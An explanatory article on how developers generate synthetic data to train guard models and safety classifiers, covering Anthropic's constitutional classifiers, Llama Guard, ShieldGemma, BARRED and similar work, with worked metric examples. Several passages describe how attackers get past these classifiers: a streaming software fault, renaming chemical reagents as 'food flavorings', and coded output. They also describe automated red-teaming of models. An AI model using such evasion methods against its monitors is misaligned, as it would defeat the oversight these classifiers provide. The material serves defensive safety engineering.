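# Synthetic training data for safety classifiers and guard models

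## What guard models are and why their training data is generated

A guard model is a language model that checks whether a user's message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, breaks a written safety policy. The broader term "safety classifier" also covers small text encoders and probes, which are simple classifiers that work on another model's internal activations. Developers train guard models on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. Other language models now generate much of that text, and often the labels too. Such text and labels are called synthetic data.

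### Where a guard model sits

A guard model can sit in front of the main model, the one that answers the user, and read each prompt first. If the prompt breaks the policy, the main model never receives it. A guard can also sit behind the main model and read the finished reply. But most chatbots display a reply while they are still producing it, so the user sees any harmful part before the guard has judged the text. The Alibaba paper *PGuard* (2026) starts from this problem. A streaming guard reads the reply as it is produced and can cut it short. Alibaba's Qwen team has released both kinds of guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one version of Qwen3Guard judges a whole prompt or reply, and the other scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears.

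Guards that score each token can misjudge a reply because half a sentence can look worse than the whole. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that token-level guards make unstable decisions and often raise false positives, though it proposes a competing method, which checks each complete sentence before releasing it. Faults in the software around a guard can also weaken it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a test in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers. One attack seemed at first to defeat the defence completely, but the cause was a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

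Most guard models run separately from the main model and require extra computation. PGuard reuses activations that the main model already computes, and its reported overhead was 0.82 to 2.26 percent on a main model with more than a hundred billion parameters.

Refusal training is a different safeguard, in which developers train the main model itself to decline harmful requests. With refusal training alone, a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safeguards) only has to get past that model. A guard model adds a second obstacle, which developers can retrain or make stricter without changing the main model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers as a further layer over models that already have safety training. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues on chemical-weapons questions, the main model alone refused 14 percent of jailbreak attempts that were not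 in the classifiers' training data. With the classifiers in place, the system refused over 95 percent.

### One exchange, two verdicts

Guard models can classify the user's message (prompt classification) or the model's reply, with the user's message as context (response classification). Moderation tools that predated guard models did not separate the two tasks. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Meta's first guard model, described in *Llama Guard*, to separate them. They argued that users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it, so the two break a policy in different ways.

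In an invented example, a school sets a policy for its homework assistant. Users may not ask it for graded work to hand in as their own, and it may not supply such work, but it may explain a subject, comment on a draft or suggest an outline. A pupil asks for a finished history essay on the causes of the First World War, written to sound like a fifteen-year-old. The assistant declines and offers five causes to start from.

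The guard model receives the policy, the pupil's message and a question: does the message violate the policy, yes or no? Like any language model, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software needs only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Google's guard model turns them into a score with a formula that *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives as

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

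where *LL* is the log-likelihood of the token, and raising either *T* or *α* pulls the score towards one half. Google's team set *T* to 1 and *α* to 0 for its published results, which leaves the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two. If the guard gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 and "No" 0.16, the score is 0.80/0.96, or 0.83. A school with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the message, and a school with a threshold of 0.9 lets it through.

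To check the reply, the software sends the model a second question with the assistant's answer added. "Yes" might get a probability of 0.05 and "No" 0.93, for a score of 0.05, so the reply passes at either threshold even though the prompt broke the policy. Llama Guard works in much the same way, but it uses the words "safe" and "unsafe" and lists any violated categories on a second line.

Response classification includes the prompt as context because a harmful reply can look harmless on its own. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers judged replies without the prompt, so attackers could hide harmful replies by getting the main model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an "exchange" classifier to address this, which reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it.

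### How to measure a guard model

Suppose that a guard model reads 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful (the figures are invented).

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 200, or 0.40. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80), or 0.53. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the guard flags, 120 of 9,900, or 1.2 percent.

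All four figures depend on the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) removes that dependence because the curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect guard scores 1. A guard that assigned scores at random would get about 0.01 on the prompts in the table, because about 1% of them are harmful.

Accuracy is misleading here because a guard that never flagged anything would be right 99 percent of the time, while the guard in the table is right 98.6 percent of the time. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in audits of OpenAI's human annotators. Nearly all items were harmless, so agreement between annotators and auditors looked high regardless of the quality of the work. The team switched to computing F1 on small samples rich in likely violations.

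F1 and precision also depend on how common harm is. On a benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the same guard's precision rises to 0.99 and its F1 to 0.88. Both fall in live traffic, where harmful prompts are rarer. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04 percent of sampled user prompts. At that rate, the guard would catch 320 of the 400 self-harm prompts in a million and wrongly flag about 12,000 others, so roughly one flag in forty would be correct.

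This arithmetic helps explain why developers often decide how many refusals they can tolerate and then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. A first classifier that takes little compute can flag far more if its flags only send the exchange to a stronger classifier. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, the first classifier sent on about a tenth of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on harmless queries over one month of traffic for the final two-stage design.

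### Why developers generate the data

The most basic reason is that harmful prompts are rare. If 0.04 percent of prompts involve self-harm, a team that wanted a thousand real examples would have to read about 2.5 million prompts picked at random. For hateful content with threats, which Markov and colleagues found in 0.017 percent of prompts, the team would have to read close to six million. Developers would also like to have examples of a new jailbreak before users try it.

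Privacy is another reason to generate training data. Chat logs hold personal information, and OpenAI could not share its test set of production traffic for privacy and legal reasons. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts in the United States for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. One practitioner said that real customer feedback must be deleted after 30 days and falls under European data-protection law, while a synthetic version avoids both constraints. The practitioners acknowledged that the law on this point is far from settled. Anthropic paid contractors to supply the benign examples for its constitutional classifiers instead of using production data.

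Hiring people is also slow and expensive. One practitioner, comparing automated attacks with hired security experts, told Kapania and colleagues that the experts might spend forty-five minutes on a single sample. Labeling harmful text also requires someone to read it, including the graphic parts.

Finally, policies change. As OpenAI points out, a conventional classifier is never given the policy itself. It learns the rules from labeled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. If a model writes the examples from the policy, the developer can edit the policy and generate new examples.

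Another answer to this last problem is to give the guard the policy at the moment of use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, as does Shieldstral, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral that takes a plain-language question as its rule. Neither removes the need for training data. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples, including unsafe texts that another model had produced by rewriting safe ones, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

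### An early test at OpenAI

OpenAI met most of these problems in 2022, when it built the classifier behind its Moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The team found hardly any public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so it wrote templates, filled them with random details and had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, produce the texts. One template asked for a forum post by a teenage friend, with some spelling errors, that included the word "camera" and avoided the phrase "self-harm". The team then labelled the results and used them to train both the first version of the classifier and the annotators. Later, when some categories still had few examples, it showed GPT-3 a few real violations, asked it to write more and sent the output to annotators.

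Another set of generated sentences addressed bias. Early versions of the classifier marked the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. The team wrote patterns such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe.

Markov and colleagues trained on each of three datasets and tested on production traffic to measure what such data contributed. The results here are AUPRC scores for four of their eight categories.

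| Category | About 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic examples raised the score in seven of the eight categories and lowered it for graphic violence. Labelled production examples raised it in all eight, and in seven of them by more than the synthetic examples had. No run used production data without synthetic data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the synthetic examples still helped once production data was included.

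In another trial, the team generated twice as much text as it had labelled data and took each label from the instruction to GPT-3, so a text counted as a violation if the prompt had asked for one. Adding this material made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that earlier studies gained from noisy data because they had almost no real labels, whereas OpenAI by then had a large, carefully labelled set. The result dates from 2022 and a much weaker generator, but labels that nobody has checked against the text can be wrong with newer generators too.

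OpenAI used active learning to get more real examples, with the current classifier helping to choose what people label next. The team selected some production samples at random, some that the classifier scored as likely violations, and some with scores closest to 0.5. Over three rounds, about 40 percent of the samples chosen through active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4 percent of random samples. For threatening hate, the rate was 22 times higher. Active learning makes better use of annotators' time, but it requires access to live traffic, which many developers of guard models do not have.

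### What a model can supply, and in what order

A training example has up to five parts that a model can produce: the prompt, the response, the label, a rationale (a written reason for the label) and, for guards that also process images, an image. Developers often mix human and generated parts. For the first Llama Guard, people wrote the prompts and labels while a model wrote the responses. ShieldGemma's training set combines mostly generated prompts and responses with human labels, and Qwen3Guard's includes generated prompts, responses and labels. Generated labels are easy to overlook, and several of the practitioners whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed did not at first think of a model's scores as synthetic data.

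Developers first split the policy into categories, and a model generates examples for each one. They then add benign counterparts, including hard negatives, which resemble harmful examples in topic or wording. For the homework assistant, a request for a practice essay question would be a hard negative. People or models label the examples, and developers select which to keep, dropping duplicates and items too easy to teach the classifier anything. They then train the classifier and test it on examples kept out of the training set. Some teams change the order. For example, Google's team selected the examples for ShieldGemma before sending them to annotators, to reduce the number of labels needed.

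Generating unsafe examples requires a model that will write them, and developers choose among three kinds. A base model has only been pretrained on large amounts of text and has not learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to do what users ask and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions without being trained to refuse.

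## From a written constitution to training examples: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers to keep attackers from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from its Claude models. The training data begins with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. Language models use the list to generate prompts, responses and labels. Anthropic's summary of the method gives the example of a constitution that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

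Sharma and colleagues described two such systems in January 2025. Outsiders attacked the first, a prototype whose constitution covered CBRN weapons, in a bug-bounty programme. Most of the published experiments on training data concern the second, a later system that covered only chemical weapons. The team withheld some details of the pipeline for security reasons and did not report the size of the training set.

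### The constitution

The harmful half of the chemical-weapons constitution has only five headings. Four cover the acquisition, production, formulation, and weaponization and delivery of chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The fifth covers getting around controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals.

The harmless half is much longer and has three groups. "Harmless chemistry" covers several dozen topics, such as baking, cleaning products and batteries, as well as very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. "Harmless non-chemistry" ranges from gardening advice to game theory. "Harmful non-chemistry" includes phishing scams, fake IDs and insider trading. The classifiers should let all of these through, even the harmful ones, because they are meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Sharma and colleagues note that they did not train the classifiers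 to flag other harmful requests, such as a plan for a bank robbery.

Some of the harmless entries use the same verbs as the harmful half but with innocent objects, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and gaining access to a college laboratory. This is presumably meant to keep the classifier from learning to react to the verbs alone. Without the examples generated from the harmless half, the classifiers lost much of their robustness.

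The chemical-weapons system served partly to show that the team could adapt the method to a new constitution, though they also improved the method. The data can train other kinds of safeguard, including probes.

### Queries, outputs and the refusal filter

A helpful-only model writes queries that cover the constitution's categories. It then writes harmful and harmless outputs for each query. Finally, a language model prompted for the task, but not specially trained for it, finds and removes accidental refusals.

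For the school's homework assistant in the earlier example, a harmful category might be "writing graded work". The generator would write a pupil's request for a finished history essay, then one reply that supplies the essay and another that only offers an outline. Both replies are on the same topic, so a classifier that reads only replies has to learn to distinguish them by what they provide.

Sharma and colleagues do not describe a separate labelling step. Each label appears to come from the category and the kind of output the team requested. Unchecked labels of this sort had made OpenAI's 2022 classifier worse. The refusal filter removes one likely source of wrong labels. Without it, a model's refusal to write a harmful reply would enter the dataset labelled "harmful", and the classifier would learn to block refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial and warn that even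 helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic, producing text that can degrade the classifier.

### Augmentation

Generated queries tend to be plainly worded, while attackers often disguise their requests. The team therefore rewrites the generated prompts and outputs in ways that should preserve their meaning. It translates them into other languages, has a language model paraphrase them, varies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the main model) and applies known jailbreak styles. It also combines these transformations, which multiplies the data quickly. Ten transformations give ten single variants of an example, and applying two different ones in sequence gives another ninety.

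A transformation can also destroy the meaning of an example. A harmful question might become so garbled that no model could answer it but still be labeled "harmful". Sharma and colleagues checked for this in their evaluation set. They gave the original question and the transformed version to a helpful-only model and discarded the transformed version if the two answers did not overlap enough. They do not say whether they ran the same check on all augmented training data.

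### Automated red teaming

Unlike augmentation, which applies fixed transformations, automated red teaming has a language model write new attacks. The model works from descriptions of known techniques, with the generated queries serving as forbidden questions. For long attacks over several turns, it first drafts an outline in stages, each covering all or part of a turn, and then writes out each stage in full. Other prompted models judge whether the target system refused and whether its output was harmful. Successful attacks go into a pool that supplies the red-teaming model with examples for later attempts.

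When the team trained classifiers on every successful attack, the classifiers refused too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks had produced harmful output from the target model that didn't answer the original question, so they mostly added noise. The team then added a stricter filter, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each output with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. An attack stayed in the dataset only if the two shared enough information.

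The red-teaming pipeline produces only harmful examples. To balance them, the team generated a nearly equal number of benign conversations about the same subjects, with questions such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two sets generally made up less than 2 percent of the training samples.

Sharma and colleagues found that this material improved the bug-bounty classifiers. They left it out of the chemical-weapons classifiers because, in preliminary experiments, the "benign" conversations lay too close to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. The two systems also differed in their constitutions, amounts of data and augmentations, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the attacks themselves helped or hurt. Still, the comparison shows that benign examples near the boundary can harm training when their labels are doubtful.

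### Benign text from people

To reduce false positives, the team added a fixed pool of harmless text from the contractors to the generated examples. For the bug-bounty system, the benign pool came from preference-modelling datasets, which developers use to teach a model which of two replies people prefer. This text gives the classifiers examples of ordinary use that are not derived from a list of categories, though it may still differ from what Claude's users write.

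### Training the input classifier

The data trains two classifiers. The input classifier classifies prompts by next-token prediction, the task language models learn in pretraining. The prompt template defines what counts as harmful, includes the conversation and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The model is trained to predict the correct next word, either "harmful" or "not". ShieldGemma uses "Yes" and "No" in the same way.

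The input classifier also learns to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the main model, or to disguise the output so that nobody could understand it without seeing the input, even if the hidden content is harmless. The output classifier sees only the replies and couldn't decode one written in a private code, so the input classifier has to stop the code before the main model adopts it.

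### Training the output classifier

The output classifier scores a reply as the main model produces it. Next-token prediction would be awkward here because the classifier would need to complete the template's sentence again and again. The team instead added a value head, a linear layer that converts the classifier's activations at each token into a single number *z*. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), turns *z* into a probability. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply.

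Training requires a target for every token, but the pipeline supplies only one label for the whole text. Sharma and colleagues use that label everywhere. For a text of *T* tokens with label *y*, which is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if not, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

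The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token-prediction loss from pretraining. It acts as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages the model from fitting the training examples too narrowly. The sum covers every prefix of the text, from the first token alone to the full text. At each prefix, the binary cross-entropy is −ln *p* if the whole text is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, so the loss is small when the prediction agrees with the final label.

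This pushes the classifier to predict harm before it appears, which is useful for stopping a reply early. But if two replies share the same innocent opening and only one turns harmful, the loss pulls the prediction for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has yet appeared. Cunningham and colleagues later described this drawback and chose a different loss for their probes partly because of it.

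The formula leaves open how to compute *p* at each prefix. The simplest choice is the current token's own score, σ(*z*). Every position then contributes directly to learning, and training is stable. In use, though, the software cannot take back a decision to stop a reply, so what matters is the highest score so far. The alternative is therefore the cumulative maximum. Sharma and colleagues move gradually from one to the other:

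$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises in a straight line to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. (The 2025 paper writes the maximum over earlier tokens only. Cunningham and colleagues include the current token when they restate the formula, and the version here follows theirs.)

An invented reply of five tokens shows the difference.

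| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mixture at ω = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the software stops the reply at the third token, regardless of the low scores that follow. If the reply was harmless, the cross-entropy terms add up to 1.40 with per-token scores and 2.91 with the cumulative maximum, which roughly doubles the penalty for the single false alarm. If the reply was harmful, the cumulative maximum lowers the total from 9.72 to 6.83, because one confident detection counts for the rest of the text. In both cases, the cumulative score is closer to what a user would experience.

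The cumulative maximum is harder to train on, however. In the bottom row, the terms for tokens 3, 4 and 5 all depend on the score at token 3, so the classifier learns nothing from its scores at tokens 4 and 5. Sharma and colleagues report that this can make training unstable, so they start with per-token scores and gradually shift to the cumulative maximum. They found that the cumulative maximum improved performance, and they credit the gradual shift with keeping training stable. In the 2026 experiments on probes, a loss that gives more weight to the highest-scoring tokens did better than the cumulative maximum.

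Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the output classifier stops replies soon enough. They ran the chemical-weapons system on 10,000 complete outputs from jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier blocked an output, they cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of the shortened outputs harmful, or 1.17 percent of all attempts.

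Both the input and output classifiers were less accurate with a value head than with next-token prediction, and the gap was larger for the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a value head adds new parameters that can overfit, and that it makes less use of what the model learned about language in pretraining. They kept the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

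### Quantity, variety and the starting model

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of the training data of different sizes to see how much the quantity of generated data mattered. With the false-positive rate held fixed, classifiers trained on more data caught a substantially larger share of jailbreak attempts. Increasing the number of transformations used in augmentation generally helped too. That experiment used only a quarter of the training tokens, so the gain could be smaller with the full dataset, which already has more examples.

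A third experiment held the data fixed and used five model sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series. Larger classifiers were consistently more robust. For input classification, they also lost less performance when attacks used transformations absent from the training data. A developer might therefore get some of the benefits of a larger or more varied dataset by using a larger classifier, though it would cost more to run.

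The tests on unfamiliar attacks are more informative about the input classifier than about the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose transformations did not appear in the training augmentations. Surprisingly, the output classifiers did better on these attempts than on familiar ones. They give two explanations. An unfamiliar prompt does not necessarily produce an unfamiliar reply, so the replies may not have been new to the output classifier. The held-back jailbreaks also tended to impair the main model, and its less coherent replies may have looked more suspicious.

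The generated examples can also be put in the prompt of a general-purpose model. The team selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless training examples that an untrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier had misclassified, and included them in its prompt for each decision. Adding examples generally improved performance but lengthened the prompt. With 32 examples, the prompted classifier still performed worse than the smaller fine-tuned ones. This supports training on the data, at least for classifiers that have to read every message with little compute.

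Classifier performance also depended on the starting model. With data and training settings held constant, the team trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the base model, a version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a helpful-only version. The base model gave the best input and output classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think that safety training gives a model a concept of harm that conflicts with the constitution. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous must unlearn this to become a classifier for chemical weapons alone. They suspect a similar cause for the helpful-only version's weaker result, but the explanation fits less well there because that version was not trained to avoid harmful subjects. Although helpful-only models are well suited to writing the harmful examples, in this test they were a poor starting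 point for a classifier trained on those examples.

Sharma and colleagues caution that they did not confirm all of their practical advice in controlled experiments. They chart the results of their experiments on scale and initialisation but give few exact figures in the text, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments without the data.

### What changed in 2026

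Cunningham and colleagues kept the synthetic-data pipeline for Constitutional Classifiers++, with a constitution covering CBRN weapons, and mostly changed the classifiers. The exchange classifier, which reads a reply together with its prompt, needed no new training method because the team applied its standard input classifier to whole exchanges. This may have worked partly because the 2025 input template already covered both user and assistant turns, including unfinished replies.

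The later systems used newer Claude models and added a probe, which the team trained on about a quarter of the exchange data. More examples did not improve the probe, though they had improved the fine-tuned classifiers of 2025. The team also trained the probe on soft labels from a larger constitutional classifier instead of the pipeline's yes-or-no labels, but found that both kinds gave similar performance. It is therefore hard to tell from the improvements over the first generation whether the generated data got better.

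Anthropic has also used this kind of data outside its research prototypes. Its account of the ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models, describes classifiers trained on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts and completions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects. When news from the Middle East prompted more conversations about nuclear weapons, a separate classifier for nuclear misuse wrongly flagged some of them. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

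For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the data with better automated red teaming, examples closer to production traffic and generated examples aimed at the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes an attempt at the last of these. HaloGuard is an open-weight prompt classifier, and its developers modelled their method on Anthropic's. Their generator writes a harmful prompt and a benign counterpart in the same call, keeping the topic and vocabulary similar but changing the intent.

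HaloGuard's developers also disclose the size and makeup of their constitution and dataset, which Anthropic does not. The constitution has 46 files, 29 for harmful subjects and 17 for ordinary benign ones, with a total of 2,940 subcategories. The released dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, an average of about 430 per subcategory, including translations and other transformed versions. Harmful prompts make up 35 percent of the dataset, ordinary benign prompts 17 percent, and benign prompts close to a harmful category 48 percent. Anthropic had found this last kind too noisy to use when it came from automated red teaming.

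## Generating data for any written policy

Anthropic's constitution covers content about weapons that almost every developer wants to block. A bank or travel site has its own rules and may have few or no labelled examples of violations. Some developers generate examples from such a policy and train a small classifier on them, which builds the rules into the classifier's weights. Others train one guard model on many policies, then give it the organisation's own policy along with each message it checks.

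### A bank's policy, worked through

Suppose a bank sets this policy for its assistant: "The assistant must not give financial advice. It may explain the bank's own products and fees." The policy is invented, but *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan, mentions a ban on financial advice as a rule that a bank's chatbot might need in addition to ordinary politeness.

A generator would first split the policy into forbidden and permitted categories. The forbidden categories might include recommending investments and recommending how much to save or borrow, while the permitted ones might include describing accounts and explaining charges.

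For a violation, the generator could write an exchange in which a customer asks whether to move her savings into the bank's share fund and the assistant tells her to move half. For a near miss, it could write one in which a customer asks how the bank's two savings accounts differ and the assistant lists their interest rates and withdrawal rules. Both exchanges are about where to put savings, but only the first reply gives advice.

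Then a customer writes that he has £5,000 he won't need for a year and asks which account is better. The assistant answers that the fixed account would pay him £200 and the instant-access account £125. The reply explains the bank's own products, which the policy's second sentence allows. But it also applies the explanation to one customer's money and leaves little doubt about what he should do, which arguably breaks the first sentence. The policy doesn't settle the case, so the bank needs a third sentence, perhaps one that allows comparisons based on a customer's own figures but not recommendations.

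### How BARRED varies and checks its examples

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method for training a classifier for one policy on generated examples alone. The method needs a task description and a few unlabelled examples of the text the classifier will read (10 to 30 in the paper's experiments). A language model generates both the training examples and their labels.

The model first lists "dimensions", the ways cases under the policy can differ. For each dimension it then proposes many possible values, with a probability for each, because a model asked for only one value tends to repeat the most typical one. For a test policy that forbids an assistant to disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees, one value was "coordinates that refer to landmarks and not to staff". The software picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and the generator writes a difficult example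 to fit them, with a reason for the label.

A debate then tests the label. An "advocate" model defends the intended label and never changes its position. Two "judge" models assess the example separately, one instructed to catch as many violations as possible and the other to read the policy strictly. If they don't both accept the label, they read the other arguments and vote again. The example enters the training set only if both judges agree with the intended label within two rounds. Otherwise, the generator receives their objections and rewrites the example, keeping the same label. The software discards the example after a set number of failures.

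In one case, the generator was supposed to write a conversation that complied with the GPS rule, but the assistant in it listed the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges called this a violation in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the assistant declines to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres. Without the debate, the first version would have entered the training data wrongly labelled as compliant. Disagreement was also common on another task, where the judges did not unanimously accept the intended label from the start in more than 30 percent of 1,350 debates.

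The debate works less well on ambiguous cases. For a policy on health advice, the generator wrote a reply that listed the symptoms of several kinds of conjunctivitis, with the intended label "not health advice". One judge objected that such details could influence a reader's decisions, and the judges still disagreed after the second round. The generator then removed the symptoms. The new example was easier to label, but it no longer tested whether describing symptoms counts as advice. The generator could easily remove the ambiguity from the bank's £5,000 case too. The classifier would then get no training on a question that customers are likely to ask, and the bank would discover the gap in its policy only if somebody read the rejected examples.

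### BARRED against larger models

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks. Two tasks came from rules for customer-service assistants: the GPS rule, and a rule that the assistant must send a set message when a user repeats themselves three times. The other two were checking whether an AI agent's plan followed its instructions and detecting health advice. The table gives accuracy on the test sets that people labelled or edited.

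| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plan | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano before training | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano after training | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
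| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The gains from training are large, but the claim that the small models consistently beat the larger ones is too strong. GPT-5-mini, which wrote and judged all the training data, ties with the trained GPT-4.1-nano on privacy and does slightly better than the trained Qwen2.5-14B on two tasks. Each test set has only 112 to 200 items, so a gap of one or two points is only a few answers. A safer conclusion is that a small classifier can roughly match GPT-5-mini on a single rule without first writing out its reasoning. On health advice, the small classifiers did much better than GPT-5-mini, perhaps because the debate removes examples on which that model's verdicts are unstable.

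In an ablation, training on unchecked examples lowered accuracy on human-labelled data from 0.85 to 0.58. Accuracy fell to 0.53 when a single model criticised and revised its own output, which Mazza and Levi attribute to the model reinforcing its first mistakes. For health advice, the generated test sets were easier than the human ones, and the trained GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.99 on generated text and 0.89 on real text.

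### When the generator has its own idea of harm

*Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes three difficulties in generating data from an organisation's policy. First, a model asked for "unsafe" examples follows the idea of harm it learned in safety training. If a travel assistant operates where alcohol is illegal, recommending a bar breaks its policy, but few models would treat that as unsafe. Second, generators tend to write harmless prompts when asked for adversarial ones, and training on these leads to over-refusal. Third, many model licences forbid using outputs to train other models, which limits the choice of generator.

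They address the first difficulty with a structured policy file that lists, for each risk, what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. The file for places where alcohol is illegal forbids information about alcoholic drinks but permits suggestions for non-alcoholic ones. A template turns the forbidden list into instructions for writing adversarial prompts. The software removes near-duplicates and keeps only the prompts that Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, rates unsafe. A model then writes replies based on the permitted list, and the software keeps only those that Granite Guardian rates safe.

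The output is therefore an adversarial prompt with a compliant reply, which suits training or testing a chatbot. A guard model would also need violating replies, which the pipeline doesn't supply, and hard negatives, which it filters out. Baracaldo and colleagues report that they successfully trained add-on weights for policy compliance, but they give no accuracy figures. For some risks, open models struggled to write malicious prompts at all, so the team had to show them more examples.

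IBM also tested whether people could write such policies. Five staff members, including legal and security experts, debated 102 draft policies, and a sixth with real authority decided which to approve. They reduced the set to 80, mainly because many drafts overlapped. In a smaller trial, three lawyers wrote a new policy from scratch. This kind of review could catch the gap in the bank's policy before a generator labels cases the policy doesn't settle.

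### Making generated violations resemble real messages

A correctly labelled example may still look unlike anything a customer would type. Lakara and colleagues address this with a generator and a "discriminator", an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other. The generator receives harmless messages from real users and a definition of the rule, and writes violations. The discriminator receives one real and one generated message, predicts which is real and outputs an explanation. An optimiser uses the explanation to rewrite the generator's prompt so that the next batch is harder to distinguish from real messages.

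The discriminator's task is to tell real messages from generated ones, not to check whether a message breaks the rule, but the team had trouble keeping the two tasks separate. All the real messages were harmless and all the generated ones were violations, so the discriminator could tell them apart by looking for harm. When the team let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's prompt too, the prompt changed from describing a "data validation expert" to describing a "content safety expert". The team then kept the discriminator's prompt fixed. A classifier trained on the same data could learn the reverse shortcut and flag text because it looks generated, so realistic violations matter for what the classifier learns from the labels, as well as for style.

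Lakara and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, for two of the bank's internal tools and tested it on real messages labelled by people. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe messages. For prompt injection (attempts to override the assistant's instructions), the trained model scored 0.92 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73. For off-topic questions, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45. When trained on data from a single pass of the generator, the same model scored 0.86 for prompt injection and 0.45 for off-topic questions.

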